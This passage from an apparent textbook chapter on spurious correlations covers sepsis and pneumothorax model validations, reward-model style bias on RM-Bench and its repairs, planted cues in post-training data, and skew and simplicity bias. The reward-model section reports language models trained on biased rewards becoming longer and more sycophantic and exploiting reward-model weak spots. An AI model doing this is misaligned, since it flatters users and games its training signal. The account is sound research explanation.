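An ordinary external test might miss this problem, because doctors everywhere use drains. The problem arises when a model trained on an archive of mostly treated patients is used in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated. Zech and colleagues warn that the model could wrongly clear these patients because they have no drain. If no one in the department has a drain, the cue can't reverse the model's ranking of patients, and the AUC depends on whatever else the model has learned. But all the scores would be lower than in the archive, so a threshold chosen on the archive could miss most cases.

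The labels are part of the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14, the public version of the NIH images, come from radiology reports and that some images taken after treatment are labelled positive. If the air has already gone, the drain may be the only visible sign that matches the label. The paper therefore repeats its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

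### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sells hospitals a model that regularly scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

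*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. That is poor but better than chance, since random alerts in 18% of stays would miss 82% of the cases.

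Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment. It also said the alerts would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC of 0.63, but local tuning might have raised it.

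Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, says that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after an intervention. Singh considers Epic's definition less useful to hospitals, but he does not think its analysis is wrong. The 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore differ in hospital, years, definition and timing.

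Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, isolated the effect of timing by keeping the model and hospital the same and varying which of the model's scores they included in the evaluation. They used data on 77,000 adults at Michigan. The first three results in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and the last from 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

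| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The drop of 0.25 between the first two rows is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 validation. Timing and definitions could therefore explain that gap without any shift between hospitals, although this does not prove that they do. The Michigan researchers suspect that the model picks up on tests and prescriptions ordered by clinicians who already suspect sepsis. Like a chest drain, these appear only after someone has recognised the problem.

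The AUC of 0.47 is the only one below chance in these hospital studies, and it is so close to 0.5 that the scores contain almost no information either way. An AUC slightly below 0.5 could also arise without a reversed cue. For instance, if the evaluation used each patient's highest score, patients treated early would have had fewer chances to score high.

Elsewhere, results for the first version varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, and sampling error explains almost none of the variation between hospitals. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model alerted staff in 4.9% of visits and caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends.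 This figure excludes cases in which the alert came outside the window, and counting them as missed lowers it to 10%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and probably differed from those in Epic's data, but the definition of sepsis differed too, so this study can't separate the two causes either.

### Validations of the second version in 2026

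Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The last column shows how many alerts were correct when each system set its threshold to catch 60% of cases.

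| Health system | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before clinicians acted | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version's score drops only a little when the test excludes everything after the clinicians' first response, so it seems to depend much less on whether they already suspect sepsis. The researchers think it does better on infections that patients have when they arrive than on those that begin in hospital, which would explain its lower scores at the first two hospital systems, both specialist centres.

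But these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform at an unfamiliar hospital, because all four systems had adjusted it to their own past patients. The alerts were also live, so they may have made the model look more accurate by prompting staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the unadjusted version silently at three hospitals near Boston, where 1,049 of 31,951 stays involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.86, within the range for the adjusted models. This calculation used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else.

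Clinicians, however, have to respond to scores as they appear, without knowing who will develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to spare staff. An early false alarm could then suppress a later, correct one. All three calculations used the same model, patients and definition of sepsis, so shift did not cause the AUC to fall from 0.86 almost to chance.

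A model that predicted the sepsis label perfectly might still raise the alert too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. This problem comes from the label, so it would remain even if every hospital had identical patients.

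### Why performance falls towards chance but rarely below it

Unlike the classifier in Colored MNIST, which relied mainly on one reversed cue, a medical model combines many cues, some of which reflect the disease itself. Suppose that a model adds up independent cues, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. Cue $i$ has weight $w_i$, and its average is higher by $d_i$ in patients with the disease. The AUC is then

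$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sqrt{2\sum_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A cue that becomes useless has $d_i = 0$, and a reversed cue has a negative $d_i$. The AUC drops below 0.5 only if the reversed cues outweigh all the cues that still work. The table shows an invented model with one core feature and four unstable cues, all with equal weights and $d_i = 0.6$ in training.

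| What happens to the four unstable cues | AUC |
|---|---|
| All keep working | 0.83 |
| Two keep working, two become useless | 0.72 |
| All become useless | 0.58 |
| Two keep working, two reverse | 0.58 |
| Two become useless, two reverse | 0.42 |
| All reverse | 0.28 |

If each of the four unstable cues is equally likely to keep working, become useless or reverse, independently of the others, the AUC falls below 0.5 in 15 of the 81 possible combinations, or 19%. If a single cue carried the weight of all four, the probability would be 33%. The AUC is even less likely to fall below 0.5 when a cue takes the same value for every patient, as hospital identity does in Indiana. Such a cue adds no noise to the ranking, and if all four behaved this way, the AUC would be 0.66 instead of 0.58.

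The calculation depends on the cues changing independently. When a hospital replaces its scanners, markers, image edges and positioning may all change together, and the model then behaves as if it had one large cue. A hospital's overall AUC can hide a reversal that affects only some patients. The model that performs best at one hospital can also perform worst for many patients at another.

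## Reward models: preferring well-presented wrong answers

In a *reward model*, unlike in most of the hospital models, unstable cues such as length and formatting can outweigh the content of a response. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores in place of human judges. They either train a language model to write responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

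### Fitting a score to human choices

The training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that an annotator chose and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between their scores $r$ into a probability that the annotator chooses $y^+$:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

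A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. The loss on a pair is the cross-entropy for the annotator's actual choice, and training minimises its average over $n$ pairs:

$$\hat{R}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\right)$$

Training a reward model is ERM in which each example is a pair of responses. When the model scores one response a point higher than the other, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other.

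Reward models learn to use length as a cue because it predicts which response annotators choose. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites work by Singhal and others on open preference datasets, in which annotators chose the longer response 56–63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data gave scores that correlated strongly with length, even though the imbalance was mild. The formula suggests one reason. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a model that uses only length minimises its loss by scoring the longer response higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. That gap corresponds to the correct probability, but anyone who picks the response with the higher score uses only the ranking. When the content gives the model no stronger evidence, the longer response therefore ranks first every time, not 60% of the time.

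### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The model gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence, which added a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

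RM-Bench consists of pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat, Liu and colleagues got it to insert factual errors into correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several solutions and used known answers or software tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. In the safety pairs, the wrong response either refuses a harmless request that sounds alarming or complies with a harmful one.

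Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The correct chat responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) in these styles. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives a 3-by-3 matrix. The table shows the reward model's accuracy in each cell for an invented example.

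| Style of the correct response | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Detailed | 88% | 72% | 50% |
| Formatted | 92% | 84% | 74% |

- *Easy accuracy* is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the richer style: (88 + 92 + 84)/3 = 88%.
- *Normal accuracy* is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match: (70 + 72 + 74)/3 = 72%.
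- *Hard accuracy* is the average of the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the richer style: (40 + 30 + 50)/3 = 40%.

A model that chose by style alone would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on all three. A default answer cannot explain high accuracy on Easy with low accuracy on Hard, as it could on HANS. In every Hard pair, the wrong response has the richer style, so the cue is reversed for a model that learned to favour rich style, as colour is in Colored MNIST.

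### What the figure of 46.6% covers

Liu and colleagues report that "state-of-the-art models" average 46.6% accuracy when style conflicts with correctness, compared with 50% for guessing. But the figure comes from one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy (70.1%) of the 36 models in their full results. It is also an average over very different domains.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content margin $m$ | Style bonus $s$ |
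|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 2.11 | 0.20 |

Outside safety, the model was right on 31% of the Hard pairs on average, far below chance. Its near-perfect safety scores bring the overall figure close to 50%.

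The last two columns estimate why. Suppose that the correct response's lead over the wrong one follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that its average is $m$ when the styles match, $m + s$ on Easy pairs and $m - s$ on Hard pairs. Easy accuracy is then $\Phi(m + s)$ and Hard accuracy is $\Phi(m - s)$, so Hard accuracy drops below 50% when the style bonus exceeds the content margin. In chat the model often recognises the error, but style counts for more. In code the style bonus is smaller, but the model can barely tell working programs from broken ones, so even a small bonus decides the outcome. (The fit is rough. For chat it implies a Normal accuracy of 73%, not 80%.)

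Of the 36 models, 26 scored below 50% on the Hard split, and scores ranged from 15.5% to 69.6%. The training data made a large difference. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models of the same size and series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset. Their Hard scores were 49.7%, 45.4%, 23.7% and 15.5%. The model with the lowest score was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It scored 87.0% on Easy and 54.2% on Normal, so its scores on the three splits are close to those of a model that follows style alone.

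A model with a high Hard score can also be biased. The two models that scored highest on Hard, with 69.6% and 69.4%, scored only 53.6% and 57.5% on Easy, so they favoured the plainer response.

### Newer models and the repairs of 2026

Some newer reward models are clearly above chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports Hard scores between 54.8% and 70.1% for six new models, with Easy scores of 90% or more. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the 2024 leader, which had 8 billion parameters and scored 46.6%. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. A larger model does not necessarily score well on Hard. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a model with 70 billion parameters that led another benchmark, RewardBench, in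 December 2025. The model scored 92.8% on Easy and 52.4% on Hard.

Shinoda and colleagues published their own fix in April 2026, and it requires no retraining. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features of a response: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, they set those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to a typical fixed value. They compare this with two methods that correct only for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it.

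Wang and colleagues' method, from September 2026, changes the weights of the training pairs and then retrains the model. To decide which pairs to change, they sample many slightly different versions of the trained network. If the versions with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. Its *susceptibility* measures this effect:

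$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on one RM-Bench split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. If a pair's susceptibility is negative, giving it more weight should reduce $\phi$. Wang and colleagues then calculated the smallest changes in weight that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by specified amounts. For the 5% of pairs whose new weight was negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

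Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, also published in September, edit only the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the network's internal features $h$. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimate the direction $C$ in which the features change with it, and remove part of the weight in that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

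With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer changes along $C$. For each new dataset, the method uses the responses and their scores to choose which attributes to edit, without labels for which responses are better.

| Repair | Reward model | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neurons | GRM, 2B | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
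| Fixed neurons | FsfairX, 7B | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Length penalty | FsfairX, 7B | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
| Length regression | FsfairX, 7B | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Reweighting, 3 targets | Gemma 2, 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Reweighting, 15 targets | Gemma 2, 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% |
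| BiasReducer | Average of five | – | – | 52.5% → 60.8% |

BiasReducer's main results cover only the Hard split, so they do not show whether Easy accuracy fell as Hard accuracy rose. In the other rows, every large gain on Hard comes with a loss on Easy. A repair that only removes the effect of style must lower the Easy score, because style had inflated it. With that effect gone, all three scores would converge near the Normal score. The Normal score changed by less than two points in every row, so none of these repairs made the model much better at recognising correct answers. The length regression overcorrected and left the model favouring shorter responses.

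Reweighting also had side effects that the averages don't show. With three targets, Easy and Hard accuracy in chat came to 65.5% and 65.9%, so style had almost no net effect there, but Hard accuracy in code stayed at 29%. On harmless requests that sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal. Using the 15 targets, which separate the domains, made the drop in Easy accuracy smaller but lowered accuracy on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 77.4% to 73.1%. With three targets it fell only to 76.0%.

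The reweighting results are also somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, the model InternLM2-7B has a Hard score of 45.1% in the original RM-Bench paper and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. Counting every pair equally, instead of every domain, would raise the original figure to about 57% and could explain most of the difference.

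### Cues planted in post-training data

Developers can also train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in the training data for three such methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and KTO learns from responses marked as good or bad. The cues affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. For instance, the good answers in one dataset always contained a date, and in another, the correct answer to a maths problem was always between 1 and 5.

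The table shows accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over three sizes of the Llama model, with the cue in 10% and then 90% of the data.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
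| Questions on a text: a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a text: answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In two further instruction tasks, accuracy was close to zero for most models whatever the share of planted cues.

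No method did best everywhere. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths and that SFT holds up better on questions about a text. The second conclusion is true of the accuracy levels but not of the size of the drop. SFT started higher on those questions, but its accuracy fell the most, while DPO's barely changed.

Planted words and dates did little harm, perhaps because a language model can add a date to a correct answer without making it wrong. But a reward model has to judge responses it did not write, and a wrong answer may include a date. The experiment did not test what happens when a planted cue reverses and accompanies wrong answers.

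### Do people simply prefer these answers?

Annotators may really like detailed, formatted answers. If so, a reward model that scores such answers highly has learned the preference it was given, and it scores poorly on RM-Bench, which tests for correctness instead. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) agree in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align. On this view, the low Hard scores come from a change in the definition of the label, as in the hospital studies that defined sepsis differently from Epic.

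The objection is persuasive for matters of taste, but less so for RM-Bench, where the wrong response is a false statement, a failed program or an unsafe answer. Someone who knew that a program did not work would have little reason to choose it for its headings. But an annotator who cannot check the program may take detail as a sign of care. The training data record the same choice whether the annotator liked the detail or missed the error, so the model cannot learn which happened. Showing people the Hard pairs with and without the errors pointed out would help separate the two explanations.

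Liu, Miao and colleagues collected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which real users' votes conflicted with style. Their five reward models agreed with the voters on only 32.8% of these pairs before the repair and 50.8% after it. The models therefore fail to predict some human preferences too. But any model that had correctly learned what people usually prefer would also do badly on these pairs, because they are exceptions.

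Frick and colleagues provide stronger evidence that length can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the style of the responses. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model and paired right answers with wrong ones. A rule that favours the longer response was right 50% of the time in maths and 48% in general knowledge, but only 31% in programming, where wrong programs tended to be longer than right ones. A preference for length learned from human votes would therefore tend to favour the wrong program. Seven of the nine trained reward models compared still scored above 50% on the programming pairs, so most of them used more than length.

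### Training a language model to maximise the score

A language model trained on a biased reward learns to produce more of whatever raises the score. Suppose that the content and style of responses vary independently, each normally distributed with variance 1, and that the reward is their sum. Choosing the best of 16 responses by content alone gives content that is on average 1.77 above the mean. Choosing by reward raises content by only 1.25 and style by the same amount, so the answers improve but also become more elaborate than they need to be.

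Liu, Miao and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they trained two language models with a reward model before and after they repaired it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the quality of the two models' responses from 1 to 10.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Average words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 |
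| Qwen3-4B | Repaired | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Repaired | 291 | 4.01 |

The original reward made Qwen's responses 21% longer with almost no gain in quality. It also made both models more sycophantic (more likely to agree with or flatter the user), while the repaired reward made them less so. The quality ratings are less certain than the word counts because the language model that judged quality may have its own style biases.

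Training on a biased reward can still be worthwhile. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose between responses and trained Llama-3-8B on those choices with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4-turbo, with GPT-4-turbo also the judge, rose from 32.1% to 49.7%, while its responses became 20% longer. After correction for the judge's bias towards longer answers, the win rate rose from 26.1% to 37.8%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The length penalty raised the corrected win rate further, to 44.0%, but lowered the uncorrected one to 46.9%. Which reward is better therefore depends on whether the win rate should be corrected for length.

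The results were less favourable when people judged the models. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1,216 points and the untrained original 1,178, which means the copy would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RM-Bench. These results do not show that style bias caused the low scores, since the reward models also differed in other ways.

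Across the nine reward models, accuracy on a model's weakest categories of prompt predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

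## Why training picks up cues that later fail

The coloured digits had noisy labels, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. This does not explain why training so often produces a model that also uses the cue on Waterbirds or MNLI, where a model could reach zero training error with the core feature alone.

### A task that ought to be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, made the task as easy as they could, so that any remaining failure would have a basic cause. They impose five conditions:

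1. The core feature determines the label in every environment.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of the core feature. If a picture shows a camel, the background says nothing more about the camel's shape.
4. The cue takes only two values in training, such as grass and sand.
5. The input lists the core feature and the cue separately, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

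Each condition rules out a known way for ERM to fail. For example, limiting the cue to two values excludes images with many weak cues. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent cues, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among them is right on practically every training image, so the training set contains practically no exceptions to the vote, even though each cue alone is wrong on about 40% of the images.

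In the simplest task that meets the conditions, the label is 1 or −1 and the core feature equals the label. The cue is also 1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples. A linear classifier computes the score $w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{cue}}x_{\text{cue}}$ and predicts its sign. The *maximum-margin* classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, approaches this classifier under standard losses if it runs long enough.

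The data contain only four different points, and the line $x_{\text{core}} = 0$ is at distance 1 from all of them. Tilting the line to use the cue would bring it closer to the points where the cue is wrong. The maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the cue, even when the cue is right 99.9% of the time. Real networks do not ignore such cues, so the four points must lack something that real data have.

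### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST images and found that the length of the weight vector grew with the number of training images. A longer weight vector means that the nearest images lie closer to the decision boundary. They suspect that a larger sample contains more of the rare, hard images, but they do not prove this.

Few training examples are exceptions to a cue, so weights with a small norm are enough to fit them. A classifier can then use the cue for the majority and add just enough of the core feature to get the exceptions right. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the norm needed to fit the exceptions and the norm needed to fit the whole training set a *geometric skew*.

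An invented example with two features shows the effect. The sign of the core feature still gives the label, but its strength now varies. It is at least 0.25 among the many examples where the cue agrees with the label. Among the few exceptions it is at least 1, because so small a group happens to contain no hard cases. The cue is always 1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weights that satisfy

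$$0.25\,w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{cue}} \geq 1, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{cue}} \geq 1$$

Using only the core feature requires $w_{\text{core}} = 4$. With both features, weights of 1.6 and 0.6 are enough, and this weight vector has length 1.71. Both classifiers get every training example right, but the one with the shorter weight vector has the wider margin.

If the cue reverses, an example of strength $s$ gets a score of $1.6s - 0.6$ in favour of the right label, so the classifier is wrong whenever $s$ is below 0.375. If strengths are spread evenly between 0.25 and 2, it is wrong in 7% of cases. Accuracy would fall below one half only if more than half of the cases in use had strengths below 0.375.

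For tasks that meet the five conditions, with a cue of 1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{exc}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\leq\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\leq\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{exc}}\|} - 1$$

Here $w_{\text{exc}}$ and $w_{\text{all}}$ are the shortest weights on the core features alone that fit the exceptions and the whole training set. In the example, their lengths are 1 and 4, so the bounds are 0 and 3, and the actual cue weight is 0.6. The bounds are loose, but they show how the cue weight depends on the exceptions. As exceptions become rarer, the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the cue then lowers a margin of about 1 by about 2, so a right answer becomes wrong. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole training set, the upper bound is zero, and so is the cue weight.

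The proof covers only linear classifiers, but the researchers found similar failures in neural networks. In one experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that all but about 20 of the 18,000 training images were bluish and the rest were greenish, regardless of the animal. On greenish test images, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a faithful copy of a bluish picture but a photographic negative of a greenish one. A pattern in the difference that indicates "cat" on almost every training image can therefore indicate "dog" on a greenish one.

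### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can take an extremely long time to discard a cue. The four-point task shows why. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is an example's score in favour of the right label. Both weights start at zero, so at first every example has the same influence. The average push on the core weight is then 1, and the average push on the cue weight is $p - (1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples for which the cue is right. If $p$ is 0.9, the push on the cue weight is 0.8.

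After training time $t$, with infinitely small steps, the score is $\ln(1 + 2pt)$ on examples that follow the cue and $\ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$ on the exceptions. These scores are the sum and the difference of the two weights, so

$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right], \qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right]$$

| Training time $t$ | Core weight, $p = 0.9$ | Cue weight, $p = 0.9$ | Cue weight ÷ core weight, $p = 0.9$ | Cue weight ÷ core weight, $p = 0.99$ |
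|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The cue weight levels off but never shrinks. Its relative influence falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically with training time. With $p = 0.9$, getting the ratio of cue weight to core weight below 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{48}$.

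In this task, however, the leftover cue weight causes no mistakes, even if the cue is reversed on every example, because the core weight is always larger. Errors appear only if the shift also weakens the core feature or strengthens the cue. At time 100 with $p = 0.9$, for instance, a reversed cue outweighs the core feature if the core feature has less than 26% of its usual strength. Statistical skew alone therefore explains why a classifier becomes fragile, but not why accuracy drops below chance.

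To find the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to exclude geometric skew. They made two copies of each image in a set, one in which an added cue agreed with the label and one in which it did not. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder images, so the geometry stays the same. The networks trained on the unbalanced set were still less robust to changes in the cue than those trained on the balanced one, for both digits and photographs of objects.

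### Simplicity bias

The explanations based on both kinds of skew assume that the core feature is no harder to compute than the cue. But recognising a bird takes more computation than recognising a blue background. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simpler of two features that predict the label.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme form in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined an easy and a hard picture into one image, with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Either half was enough to predict the label in training. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomised the digit in the test images but barely changed when they randomised the vehicle, so the networks had learned almost nothing useful about the vehicles. Randomising the digit only removes its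 information, so accuracy stops at chance. Reversing it, with a 1 above every car and a 0 above every truck, should push accuracy close to zero.

Simplicity bias can do harm even when a cue isn't misleading. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same slices of prostate tissue. The first was the colour image of stained tissue that pathologists normally use. The second was an infrared image, which measures how strongly each point absorbs light in ten bands and so reveals its chemistry. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network on each kind of image to detect tumours, then tested both networks on new patients.

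| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared, averaged into a single spectrum | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| Stained image that a network generated from the infrared one | 89.5% | 83.2% |

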